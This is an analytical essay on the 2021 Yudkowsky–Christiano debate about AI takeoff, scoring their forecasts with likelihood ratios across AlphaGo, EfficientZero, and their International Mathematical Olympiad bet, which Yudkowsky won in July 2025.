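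Cotra thought Yudkowsky had strong views on timing. As evidence, she cited the Caplan bet and a forecast that the world had a more than two-thirds chance of ending by 2030. Rob Bensinger later added a note saying that Yudkowsky had never made that forecast and that it came from a misunderstanding. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had called the bet something of a joke. Cotra thought this helped her case, because the joke was that surviving until 2030 was the most Yudkowsky could reasonably hope for.

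Yudkowsky answered that he disagreed with the superforecasters about the final phase but knew of few disagreements about the period long before it. These positions are consistent, because two people can disagree about when that phase will come and still agree about what the world will look like until then.

But Cotra was right that a view on timing is testable, because the world's survival to a given date is evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of ending the world by 2030 and another gives it 10%. If the world is still here in 2030, that favours the second forecaster by 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8 to 1, even if the two agreed about everything else. To be tested this way, Yudkowsky would have had to state his probabilities for particular dates.

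### Betting on a basket

Yudkowsky said that in 2015 he could have predicted that AI would jump ahead of its trend somewhere, but not that it would do so in Go. This suggested betting on a basket of trends, and he asked whether Christiano would sell him cheap insurance against all of them breaking upwards.

Yudkowsky and Christiano soon got sidetracked by financial options. Yudkowsky argued that someone who expected a smooth world should sell insurance against a stock market crash for less than the going price. Christiano answered that the price implied far more frequent crashes than really happen, because people need money most when markets fall, and that he would take that into account too. Someone who pays $10 for insurance that pays out $100 may think the chance of a crash is below 10%. Christiano was happy to sell insurance against sharp rises at better than market odds. It is simpler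 to compare forecasts by scoring the probabilities, without involving money.

Cotra proposed a cleaner version: they would choose a set of performance measures and count how many rose faster over two or three years than the growth in model size implied. Christiano was ready to accept almost any such count. Yudkowsky was nervous about how to define a break, and expected both of them to look up the historical rate and agree. He thought they might do better if they could see only the values for two consecutive years and not the graphs. Christiano later passed on a definition he credited to Holden Karnofsky, which was to take ten quantities and count those that have one year with four times as much change as any earlier year.

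In the comments Christiano gave an example of how a basket would work. Yudkowsky gives each of several items a 20% chance of a surprise, and Christiano gives each 5%. If there are five items and none brings a surprise, the likelihood ratio is

0.95⁵ / 0.80⁵ = 0.774 / 0.328 = 2.4

or 2.4 to 1 for Christiano. He also asked what they would learn if two items out of twenty brought surprises. The ratio is then

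(0.05² × 0.95¹⁸) / (0.20² × 0.80¹⁸) = 1.4

which is very little for so much work. Two in twenty is 10%, and that lies between the two forecasts. Other results from the same basket would be more informative:

| Surprises in 20 | Probability if each has a 5% chance | Probability if each has a 20% chance | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 1% | 31 to 1 for Christiano |
| 1 | 38% | 6% | 6.5 to 1 for Christiano |
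| 2 | 19% | 14% | 1.4 to 1 for Christiano |
| 3 | 6% | 21% | 3.4 to 1 for Yudkowsky |
| 4 | 1% | 22% | 16 to 1 for Yudkowsky |

A single surprise favours Yudkowsky by 4 to 1, while an item without one favours Christiano by only about 1.2 to 1, so it takes eight items without a surprise to cancel one surprise. People remember only the surprises. Three surprises taken alone look like evidence of 64 to 1 for Yudkowsky, but if they were the only three in a basket of 60 items, the whole record would favour Christiano by about 280 to 1.

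Forecasters have to state their probabilities before the outcome is known. Someone who says after a surprise that he would have given it 20% has not been scored on all the other events he would have given 20% that didn't happen.

The calculation also assumes that the items are independent, but AI benchmark scores are not, because one better training method can raise many of them at once. If five items always moved together, five quiet results would provide no more evidence than one, and the ratio would be 1.2 to 1 instead of 2.4 to 1.

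### Signs of being in the other person's world

In a later round, Yudkowsky suggested putting off formal bets and asking what would make each of them worry that the other was right. Christiano said he would worry if AI could fully replace programmers while investment in improving it stayed small. Shulman said he would worry if one discovery, rather than greater scale, suddenly improved AI's performance on programming tasks or on problems from the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest. Yudkowsky agreed that this was much more likely on his view, though he did not specifically predict it for the next three years. Shulman also forecast enormous growth in the use of AI chips, but Yudkowsky found that plausible too.

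Yudkowsky then asked about a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Christiano gave one chance in three to a proof before world growth reached a sustained 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky gave it more than 90%. On those figures, a proof would favour Yudkowsky's view by 2.7 to 1. But Yudkowsky was confident only that the growth would not come first. He put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at about 40% if the end came within five years and 65% if it took longer, which lowers the ratio to between 1.2 and 2 to 1. He put most of the remaining probability on the world ending before either the proof or the growth, in which case nobody could collect on a bet.

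Bensinger questioned whether many of the proposed topics were relevant. He imagined two universes, only one of which contains an algorithm that can reason like a scientist on modest hardware, and saw no reason why ships or bridges should grow more smoothly in one than in the other. Shulman answered that one idea has seldom produced a huge leap in the history of technology, including computer science. That is a good reason to start with a low probability for such a leap in AI, but it doesn't make the size of next year's bridges a good test. Bets on anything in science or technology, which Christiano offered, would have tested who was the better forecaster in general, and only indirectly who was right about takeoff.

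The most productive approach was to ask Christiano what kind of past event he did not expect to happen again. He said he would be very surprised if, within a few years, a clever new idea helped as much as quadrupling spending on computing. Yudkowsky thought he would very probably win on that question. They checked Christiano's claim against the transformer, the 2017 network design behind modern language models. Christiano read the original paper as showing that the transformer cut the computing needed for translation about 100-fold for English to German and 10-fold for English to French. He counted this as evidence against his view but kept his forecast. He said that if DeepMind beat Google's translation team by a factor of ten the following year, that would count significantly against him.

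Yudkowsky tested the wording on an invented case. In 2023 DeepMind releases a translation system nearly as good as a person, with a graph showing that it matches the previous best system using one-twelfth of the computing. A critic objects that the previous best was a year old and lacked a newer training trick. Christiano said he would also want to know how good Google's own translator was by then and whether the new product had a market. They left the terms open, and Yudkowsky doubted that companies would publish computing figures for their most expensive models. Christiano expected that in practice no measure people were tracking would jump. He predicted that Yudkowsky would point to some new application and that he himself would reply that it wasn't worth much.

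One exchange in the comments avoided most of these difficulties. Christiano said he would be pretty surprised if romantic chatbots earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky's impression was that chatbots would reach $1 billion before cars could drive freely on ordinary roads. The question could have been settled in either man's favor while the world was still intact, and they didn't need to agree on a date. It also bore on the part of Yudkowsky's theory that says AI will make money first where regulators are absent. But he suspected that Chinese chatbots might already be earning that much, and that self-driving cars might reach $10 billion in some restricted niche. To turn the exchange into a usable forecast, they needed to check what both industries were already earning, define each industry and give probabilities, but they did none of these.

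### A procedure

They settled on only one question, about the Mathematical Olympiad, after both had given numbers in a similar exchange. Two forecasters could find such a question faster as follows.

1. Each writes down estimates for a dozen or more quantities without seeing the other's, and a third person reveals them together. Christiano suggested recording a quick guess first and a revised figure after comments from people who know the field, so that a reviewer can score instinct and research separately.
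2. They keep the quantities that both understand well enough to give a probability and on which they differ. For each one, they ask whether it would really turn out differently if the other person were right about the larger question.
3. They combine these into a basket, with items chosen by each side, and write down how many surprises they expect. Items that are likely to move together count as one.
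4. They fix the source of the data, the closing date and the definition of a surprise, and then try the rule on an awkward invented case. If only one of them could gain anything before the closing date, they change the question.

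## How to score past surprises without hindsight

Yudkowsky and Christiano had no settled bets to compare, so they argued about events that had already happened. Yudkowsky had cited AlphaGo against people who rely on smooth trends, and in November 2021 he made a stronger claim about the program EfficientZero. Christiano had not published a forecast of either.

Anyone judging a past surprise already knows how it ended, so they can easily find a graph on which the event looks predictable, or an expert who had thought it was far off. Yudkowsky suspected Christiano of relying on such a graph, and Christiano suspected Yudkowsky of relying on such an expert.

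### Recover the forecasts people made at the time

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015. DeepMind didn't announce the result until 27 January 2016, and in March the program beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) called this a milestone reached "a decade earlier than many predicted". But Google owned DeepMind and had an incentive to make the win sound surprising. Christiano complained that DeepMind's marketers could always find an expert who had made a really bad forecast.

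Forecasts from before the announcement are better evidence, and they varied a lot:

| Forecaster | Year | When computers would beat the best players |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer | 2011 | about 2015 |
| Rémi Coulom, author of the Go program Crazy Stone | 2014 | in about ten years |
| Nick Bostrom, a philosopher | 2014 | in about ten years, if the trend continued |
| Michael Bowling, a researcher on game-playing AI | 2015 | within five years |

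We have Bowling's answer only from someone else's account, written after the announcement, so it deserves less weight. Go players seem to have been more surprised than programmers. CTV News' *Human champion confident of beating computer in ancient Chinese game* reported that the Go community had expected to wait a few generations.

Yamashita and Bostrom both extended the trend, but their dates were about nine years apart. AlphaGo came a year after Yamashita's date and about eight years before Bostrom's. Progress slowed after Yamashita made his forecast, so he might have chosen a later date if he had repeated the exercise in 2015. Even so, there was no single trend forecast for AlphaGo to refute.

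### Separate the announcement from the match

In September 2021 Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol. He said he had bet with them and grew nervous only in the last days, when he suggested that a friend buy out of a bet.

A commenter checked the archives and found that on 8 March 2016, the day before the first game, the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning. Its forecast had been fairly stable since early February. Metaculus gave 64%. The commenter thought this should make readers trust superforecasters a little more and Yudkowsky a little less.

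Yudkowsky replied that anyone can forecast on those sites and that he had meant superforecasters. The archives partly support him. In one discussion on Good Judgment Open, a superforecaster gave AlphaGo a 10% chance and then 5%, while some other users were above 60%. In another, a second superforecaster gave it 8%, but added that the site was technically a game and that the figure was partly a way of playing it. Two forecasters are too few to confirm the 20% average, but forecasts like theirs could explain Yudkowsky's impression.

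The superforecaster at 5% reasoned from chess. Computers had needed nine years to get from beating an International Master to beating the world champion, so five months seemed far too short for a similar leap in Go. Another user asked why DeepMind would schedule the match for March and offer a $1 million prize if it expected to lose. The superforecaster was reluctant to give this much weight, but it was the better argument, because only DeepMind knew how much AlphaGo had improved.

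By March, most forecasters on these sites expected AlphaGo to win, so the match itself should not have surprised them much. The bigger surprise had come in January. On 22 December 2015, Adrian (2015) had posted the Metaculus question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human*, which covered a win over any professional. It closed on 1 March at 90%. One of the 2021 commenters put the earlier figure at about 20%, and argued that Yudkowsky needed only a large jump in expectations, whichever match had caused it.

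That is a fair defence of his argument, though it doesn't show that he remembered correctly. But the question covered only 2016, and a low probability for one year doesn't mean a forecaster thinks the event is far away. Someone who expects a breakthrough within ten years, and considers each year equally likely, gives each year 10% and will seem to have been surprised whenever it comes.

### Use a unit older than the event

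How far AlphaGo departed from the trend depends on the unit. Amateur Go players measure differences in strength by handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker player places on the board before the game. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that programs had improved by about one stone a year, though unevenly. In one series of challenge matches, the handicap the best program needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, and at another point it stayed the same for three years.

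Christiano applied this rate to AlphaGo on 21 September 2021. The best programs of 2012 played at about the level of a 4 or 5 dan amateur, well above most club players. He put the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui four or five stones above those programs, which is roughly on trend. He thought the best humans were only one or two stones stronger than that version, so programs following the old trend would have matched the best humans between about 2017 and 2019.

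DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, learned only by playing against itself and was about eight stones stronger than the earlier AlphaGo. Christiano attributed about three of those stones to greater computing power and concluded that DeepMind was about five years ahead of its nearest competitor.

Yudkowsky suspected that hindsight had influenced the choice of handicap stones as the measure, although Grace had used them two years before AlphaGo's first win. He thought Elo, the standard chess rating scale, was the obvious measure. He also doubted that a program could be eight stones better than AlphaGo, since he would not have been surprised if even a perfect player couldn't beat Lee Sedol after giving him nine stones. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, notes that the top ranks seem to be closer together than the lower ones, so a count of ranks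 can hide a large difference near the top.

Christiano explained that by a stone he meant a fixed Elo difference of about 230 points, which gives the stronger player about a 79% chance of winning an even game. He then redid the sum in Elo. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and DeepMind's figures put AlphaGo Zero about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs:

3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress

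16 − 5 = 11 years ahead of schedule

Christiano subtracted at least two years for better hardware and some more for self-play, which exaggerates rating differences, and got seven to nine years. His final estimate was ten years, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5". Yudkowsky's suspicion about the unit was wrong, but his objection led Christiano to double his estimate of the break.

Christiano's explanation for the break was that hardly anyone had invested in playing Go better. According to Grace's 2013 report, most Go programs came from individuals, pairs or university groups, while DeepMind had 15 to 20 people. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* estimates that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million. AlphaGo also used far more hardware than earlier programs. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, lists a November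 2014 event that used two-core laptops, whereas AlphaGo used 1,202 processors less than a year later. If that was a 600-fold increase, it was about nine doublings. Grace found that each doubling added around 100 points, so the hardware could account for up to 900 points, or four stones, before allowing for diminishing returns.

A hardware change alone can also create a break in a graph. One long-running list of chess ratings showed almost no progress between 2007 and 2012 except for a single jump at the end of 2008. Its maintainers had switched to faster computers just as a much stronger program came out, and the new computers by themselves added roughly 120 points.

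Money and hardware don't fully explain the progress in Go. Shortly before DeepMind's announcement, a Facebook program that used neural networks gained two or three ranks in a few months with only one or two people working on it. This suggests that a new idea had made fast progress possible for a small team, as Yudkowsky would expect. But Christiano's explanation was available in advance. About a year earlier, researchers at a meeting on game AI had reportedly agreed that a concerted effort by a company like Google could speed up progress in Go.

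### Check how fast the field was already moving

On 3 November 2021, Yudkowsky raised his second example, EfficientZero, which had learned to play old Atari video games in 100,000 steps each, or about two hours of play. The benchmark, Atari 100k, measures how quickly a program learns, so a program that reaches much higher scores after weeks of play can still do badly on it.

Yudkowsky wrote that the EfficientZero result, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. He thought this line of research was the closest thing to a route to general intelligence, and he believed DeepMind had put substantial effort into MuZero, the program that EfficientZero improved on.

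The paper reported scores 170% and 180% better than the previous best, depending on the kind of average. Rohin Shah first read this as 1.7 and 1.8 times the old score, then realised it meant 2.7 and 2.8 times. Yudkowsky argued that neither way of stating the gain was useful, and wanted to know how much more practice the older program would need to catch up. DeepMind had trained MuZero on 200 million frames, which made the gain look like a factor of hundreds, but MuZero had apparently also ended up playing better. The writer Gwern Branwen compared the two programs at the same level of play and guessed that the older one would need about four times as much practice.

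Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that this was the right kind of measure, but Christiano also wanted to know the earlier rate of progress. He guessed that MuZero was twice as efficient as the best program from a year earlier, which was perhaps four times as efficient as the best from the year before that. If so, efficiency had grown eightfold in two years, or 2.8 times a year. At that rate a fourfold gain takes 16 months, so EfficientZero was about four months ahead of schedule. Christiano suspected the true gain was larger than fourfold. If it was tenfold, EfficientZero was about 15 months ahead, still far less than the ten years he had accepted for Go.

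SPR, a program from a smaller academic group, was ahead of MuZero in late 2020, so MuZero did not hold the record. SPR was better at predicting what would happen next in a game, while MuZero was better at planning because it searched through possible moves. EfficientZero combined the two methods. It compared its prediction of the next situation with what came next, so at each step it had hundreds of numbers to learn from instead of only a score.

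Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, called the idea "super obvious" and said people had discussed it around 2018. Christiano thought academics would have predicted a large gain if asked beforehand, and would have said they hadn't tried it because MuZero was hard to reproduce. He also admitted that Yudkowsky might not trust such a judgement in hindsight. He was right to admit this, since nobody had asked the academics beforehand.

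### Apply the same excuse to both sides

Christiano's main defence was that few people cared about this benchmark. He expects smooth progress on problems that attract a lot of work, usually because solving them is worth a lot of money. Learning Atari games in two hours was worth almost nothing. He said he would have been more surprised if DeepMind had already made a similar effort and failed. In that case he would have given a new project of the same size only a 10–20% chance of big progress.

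Richard Ngo suggested the objection that if DeepMind had neglected this benchmark despite caring about games and about learning from less data, then people aiming at general AI do sometimes neglect promising directions. Christiano thought there was about an even chance that DeepMind also considered the benchmark uninteresting. Shah, who worked there, said the company was large and varied enough that at least some of the relevant people would disagree.

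One of Yudkowsky's better replies was that if a jump in 2021 doesn't count against Christiano's view because the area was neglected, the research that leads to the first world-changing AI may be just as neglected, and a jump may happen there too. Christiano agreed that his view depended on that research not being so neglected. He expected anything close to such an AI to attract far more work than language models did in 2021, and at least 1,000 times as much as learning Atari games quickly did.

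Yudkowsky also pointed out that the same excuse would rule out evidence for Christiano's view. On 19 October he had posted a graph of AI benchmark results as a small piece of such evidence. Most of those benchmarks weren't profitable either, so he asked why they should count if EfficientZero didn't. Christiano answered only that most things people work on a lot improve gradually. Yudkowsky was right, because a scorer who leaves out jumps on neglected benchmarks must also leave out smooth progress on them.

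### What would seriously challenge Christiano's view

Yudkowsky then asked what would count against Christiano's view before world-changing AI was obviously imminent. Christiano said that his view would be seriously challenged by even one case of a clever insight producing a big AI application in a field that wasn't crowded. This would hold even if the stakes were a few orders of magnitude below those of world-changing AI, and a case closer to that level would falsify his view. For example, he would be really surprised if the Atari paper turned out to be a crucial ingredient in making robots learn well, because much larger teams were working on that at laboratories with over $100 million in funding.

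This was a real concession, because such an event could happen years before the end. But Christiano did not say how big the application had to be, or how few people had to work in a field for it to count as uncrowded. When Yudkowsky asked about a company that suddenly brought out excellent machine translation in 2022, Christiano said he would first need to know how many people at Google worked on translation and how much it earned. Someone could have looked up both figures in 2021 and set a threshold. Without a threshold set in advance, people can argue after any surprise about whether the field had been crowded.

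Yudkowsky thought the software industry had already failed the test, because small teams often beat large corporations between 1980 and 2000. Christiano did not dispute the history and said he would rather make predictions.

### Count the quiet cases and ask for both probabilities

Christiano said that to judge how much EfficientZero counted against him, one had to weigh it against all the times researchers did not beat the previous record by a wide margin. The same applies to the superforecasters of 2016. The one who gave AlphaGo a 5% chance was forecasting about 50 questions at the time. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 5% to each of 50 events, two or three of them should be expected to happen, so the AlphaGo forecast alone can't show that this person was a bad forecaster. Similarly, the superforecaster who gave 8% defended going against the crowd by listing three earlier questions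 on which they had been right and the crowd wrong, but didn't say how often the crowd had been right when they were wrong.

Finally, a scorer needs the probability that each view would have given the event beforehand. Christiano put the chance of a jump like EfficientZero somewhat above 10%, given how little work had gone into the benchmark. He accepted that the result was evidence for Yudkowsky if Yudkowsky's expectations were even a bit more spread out than his own. If Yudkowsky had given such a jump a 20% chance, the result would have favoured his view by a little under 2 to 1, but he never gave a figure.

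Yudkowsky hadn't foreseen the break in Go either, so he can't claim to have given it a high probability. The only probability either man attached to AlphaGo beating Lee Sedol is the 20% that Yudkowsky remembers accepting. The crowd put it at 65%, so AlphaGo's win favours the crowd's forecast over the 20% by more than 3 to 1.

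## The bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano gave probabilities for one event before it happened. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with three problems to solve in four and a half hours on each of two days. Each problem is worth 7 points. A gold medal takes four complete solutions in some years and five in others. The IMO Grand Challenge is a public challenge to build an AI that can win gold.

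### How the numbers came about

In November 2021, in the comments under one of the published logs, Yudkowsky wrote that he had a hunch that computer theorem proving was missing an idea like the one that had made AlphaGo possible, because the methods then in use seemed odd to him. He said he would not be surprised at all if AI solved some impressive theorem-proving problems in 2023 and met the challenge in 2024. Christiano put the chance of success in 2024 at about 1%. He soon raised that to 2%, and gave less than 4% to success by the end of 2025.

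A commenter mentioned that forecasters on Metaculus gave the challenge about an 8% chance of being met by 2025, and Yudkowsky doubled that, answering that his own probability was at least 16%. He then noticed that the challenge required the AI to be open source, which Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) also requires. He dropped that condition because he was forecasting what AI could do, not what companies would publish, and Christiano didn't care about it either. The event is more likely without the condition, so Yudkowsky was probably closer to the Metaculus forecast than the doubling suggests.

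Christiano had competed in the Olympiad in 2008 and at first relied on his memory of it. Then he went through the previous ten years' exams and considered how a very impressive automated prover would do. He thought it could plausibly win gold in two of those years, would have a tough time in four and would probably fail in the other four. He had forgotten how often solving four problems was enough for gold, and AI developers could try every year until they got an easy exam. So he raised his probability of an AI winning gold to 8% and kept his probability of one solving the hardest problem at 4%.

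### The terms

Christiano (2022) published the final terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022, just after OpenAI announced a prover that had solved two Olympiad problems. The stake was credibility rather than money.

| Event, at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| An AI built before the contest can win gold within the time limits | below 8% | above 16% |
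| Such an AI can solve the hardest problem | below 4% | no figure |

After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano said he would treat the 16% as exact. Silver and bronze medals would not count for either man. Christiano thought them much more likely than gold, at perhaps 20%.

The "hardest problem" was normally problem 6. Problem 3 replaced it if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Computers can often solve geometry and algebra problems by long calculation, but Christiano expected the hardest combinatorics problems to need ideas that machines lacked. Commenters warned that the rule could still pick a problem that was hard for people and easy for a machine.

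Yudkowsky and Christiano had also described slightly different events. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, and Christiano of an AI built before the contest. Before the 2025 Olympiad, Christiano wrote detailed judging rules on the page of Manifold's prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He preferred his own version because nobody would have to judge whether an AI had already seen the problems. He would have given a probability of 10% if companies could have attempted the 2025 paper until December.

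### What happened in July 2025

DeepMind had come close in 2024, when its systems solved four of the six problems and reached the silver standard. But people first translated the problems into formal mathematical language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them (Willison, 2025).

According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025), the next contest was on 15 and 16 July 2025. On Saturday 19 July, OpenAI announced that its experimental language model had solved problems 1 to 5 and scored 35 points out of 42. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) reproduces the company's account of the conditions. The model read the official problems and wrote proofs in ordinary language during two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Three former medallists graded each proof and had to agree on the score.

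DeepMind announced on the Monday that a version of its Gemini model had solved the same five problems, also within the time limit. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that Olympiad coordinators graded the model's proofs and that the contest's president confirmed its score of 35 points. The minimum score for gold that year was 35.

The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results with those of students, because changes in format make an enormous difference. For example, a team leader could collect six students' answers and submit only the best. Christiano's rules already addressed much of this. An AI could generate many candidate proofs but had to choose one itself, and a company could not run a hundred full attempts and report only the winning one. The table applies the main rules.

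| Clause | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| An Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 | July 2025, the last that counted | Yes |
| AI built before the contest | Both results came within five days, and Christiano had promised the benefit of the doubt for a week | Yes |
| 4.5 hours for each day's problems | Both companies kept to the limit | Yes |
| Gold without partial credit | Five complete solutions, exactly enough | Yes |
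| Open-source AI | Both men had dropped this condition | Not needed |
| Hardest problem solved | Neither AI solved it | No |

Under Christiano's rule, problem 6 counted as the hardest because it was combinatorics and problem 3 was number theory. OpenAI's model produced no solution to problem 6. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), several AI systems scored a perfect 42 at the July 2026 Olympiad, which meant solving the hardest problem, but this was a year too late for the bet.

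So Yudkowsky won the bet on the gold medal. A comment under Christiano's post reports that the market resolved to "yes" and that Christiano confirmed it. Before the contest, Yudkowsky had written on Manifold that he expected the two of them to work out how the debate had settled and hoped they would write it up. Neither seems to have published such an account.

### What 2 to 1 is worth

Yudkowsky gave the gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so the likelihood ratio is 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky. A reader who had trusted them equally should now put two-thirds of the weight on Yudkowsky's forecast. A reader who had favoured Christiano 4 to 1 should now favour him 2 to 1.

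If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been

0.92 / 0.84 = 1.1

or 1.1 to 1 for Christiano, which would have moved the first reader only from 50% to 52%. Going through the old exam papers had halved Christiano's loss, because at his earlier figure of 4% the ratio would have been 4 to 1.

The hardest-problem clause went Christiano's way, but nobody can score it properly without a figure from Yudkowsky. It also overlaps with the gold medal, so the two ratios can't simply be multiplied. Suppose that any AI able to solve the hardest problem would also win gold. Christiano then gave 8% − 4% = 4% to what happened, a gold medal without the hardest problem. The combined result depends on what Yudkowsky would have said:

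| Yudkowsky's chance for the hardest problem | His chance of gold without it | Combined ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 12% | 3 to 1 for Yudkowsky |
| 8% | 8% | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky |
| 12% | 4% | even |

In the comment thread, Christiano proposed a side bet on whether an AI that won gold would solve all six problems. He gave this 20% and guessed that Yudkowsky might give it 50%, since Yudkowsky expected AI to jump straight past human level. On those numbers, a score of five problems favours Christiano by 0.8 to 0.5, or 1.6 to 1, which reduces Yudkowsky's 2 to 1 advantage from the gold medal to 1.25 to 1. But Yudkowsky never accepted the 50%, so the 2 to 1 is the only result either man can fairly claim.

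It measures how accurate two forecasts were, and people may reasonably change their trust in the men's wider views by less than that. One commenter thought an update of about 1.05 to 1 would be more sensible, given how little work had gone into the forecasts. Christiano had first written that Yudkowsky should get twice as much weight if he won, but agreed that this was too strong as advice and moved it to a footnote.

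### How other forecasters did

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened at the Olympiad. The comparison with Christiano and Yudkowsky is rough, because the forecasters had several months more information and their questions were worded differently.

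| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% |
| Experts in the tournament | 8.6% |
| Metaculus, November 2021 (open-source AI) | about 8% |
| Christiano | 8% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2.3% |

Christiano's forecast was close to the experts'. He had expected to beat the superforecasters on machine learning, and he did, assigning 3.5 times as much probability as they did to the actual outcome. Yudkowsky, who did not defer to the superforecasters here, assigned 7 times as much as they did. In July 2025, a year after the silver medal, the market on the bet stood at only about 40% just before OpenAI's announcement.

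People made similar mistakes about MATH, the benchmark that Cotra had suggested for a bet. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of MATH scores on the site Hypermind in August 2021, when the best score was 6.9%. Steinhardt (2023) followed up on these forecasts in *AI forecasting two years in*. Barnett (2021) asked a similar question about the start of 2025 in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*.

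| Date | Hypermind forecast from 2021 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8%, reached by January |

By 2022, AI had almost reached the level forecast for 2025. The 50.3% came from Google's Minerva model, which was released on the day the 2022 forecast closed. If Google had released it a day later, that forecast would have looked much more accurate. An informal forecast by Alexander Wei, who later led OpenAI's Olympiad project, was also too low. As Steinhardt's student in 2021, he predicted 30% for July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

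In the tournament, experts gave a 21.4% probability to the MATH result that occurred, and superforecasters gave it 9.3%. Many superforecasters had missed Minerva at first. In the opening round, they were 95% confident that the best score in 2024 would be no higher than 55%, although the best score at the time was already about 50%.

Steinhardt's own forecast, made in July 2022 after Minerva, was much better. The 2023 score fell near the middle of his range, at the 41st percentile. He looked at the overall trend and also listed specific ways to improve the score, such as larger models and better prompts, estimating what each would add. He forgot that larger models would also train on more data, but most of the improvements he listed happened. His method combined trend extrapolation with a small mechanism model, and the forecast covered only one year.

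### What the result tests

Neither man derived his Olympiad number from the method he was defending. Christiano had no trend to extrapolate, because hardly anyone had been trying to prove theorems with AI, and he called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. His claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields didn't apply to such a neglected one. Yudkowsky's hunch about a missing idea was at least a claim about mechanism, but he didn't derive the 16% from it, and it didn't depend on his theory of how AI takes over. After the result came in, one reader of Christiano's post admitted they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

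Christiano later thought he had made the common mistake of overestimating how hard a task is for a machine because he knew it well himself. He also suspected a selection effect, since Yudkowsky had picked the topic on which they differed most. But he didn't think this explained his whole error, and said that public progress in AI mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

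He had nevertheless planned to revise his forecasts substantially if AI won gold, raising his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to 40% and of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. These changes would multiply the odds by 2 and 2.3 respectively. He reasoned that a gold medal would show that progress depended more on engineering effort and on what people chose to work on than on gradually making models larger.

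The change in dates is easy to defend, because AI did something difficult sooner than he expected. The case for a fast takeoff depends on how AI did it. OpenAI said that a small team had succeeded with an idea few people believed in, which resembles the kind of event Yudkowsky expects. But DeepMind got the same score at the same contest with a somewhat different method, and a third company, Harmonic, solved the same five problems with formal proofs. Because three groups succeeded at about the same time, it is hard to credit one decisive insight. AI had also progressed through intermediate stages, though very fast, from solving two Olympiad problems in early 2022 to a silver medal in 2024 and a gold in 2025.

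Luck with the choice of problems also mattered. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Chen rated the five solved problems at 25 or below and the sixth at 50, a level that only two other Olympiad problems had reached since 2000. Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 in May 2025, and DeepMind's 2024 system had solved one rated 40. Epoch AI concluded that the new models were more reliable, since they got five proofs right with a single submission each, but had shown no new kind of ability. Christiano had feared that an easy exam would let AI win gold in this way, without solving a really hard problem. If the 2025 exam had included one more hard problem, the same models might have missed gold, and the bet would have counted slightly in his favour.

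A longer series of bets would reduce the effect of luck, but it might still provide little evidence about takeoff. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on 38 short-range questions with their estimates of long-run risks to humanity and found correlations close to zero. Accuracy on the short-range questions therefore gave no reason to prefer one view of the long-run risks over another.

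## How the 2021 statements compare with events to the end of 2026

Christiano and Yudkowsky bet only on the Mathematical Olympiad, but the September 2021 logs contain many other statements about what AI would do, what it would earn and what companies would spend on it. Few of these came with a probability or a deadline, so a reader can't calculate likelihood ratios and can only judge roughly which man each outcome would have surprised more. An outcome that both would have expected favours neither, even if only one of them predicted it in the logs.

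| Statement in 2021 | The other man's position | By late 2026 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, firmly: coding assistants improve by small steps and greatly speed up coding | Yudkowsky expected jumps, but could also accept five years of stagnation | Steady, fast improvement and a $34 billion market | Christiano, slightly |
| Christiano, as a guess: revenue from Codex starts below $10 million a year and doubles annually | No forecast | A rival product earns about $15 billion a year after a fivefold jump in four months | Yudkowsky, slightly |
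| Christiano, firmly: AI automates AI research gradually | Yudkowsky doubted that AI would do all of it before the end | AI writes most of Anthropic's code, and people direct the research | Christiano |
| Christiano, firmly: investment in AI rises to extreme levels | Yudkowsky's model allowed growth but came close to ruling out trillions | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year | Christiano, slightly |
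| Christiano, fairly firmly: Nvidia loses its markup and lags other AI-exposed firms | No forecast | Higher markup, and shares far ahead | Counts against Christiano |
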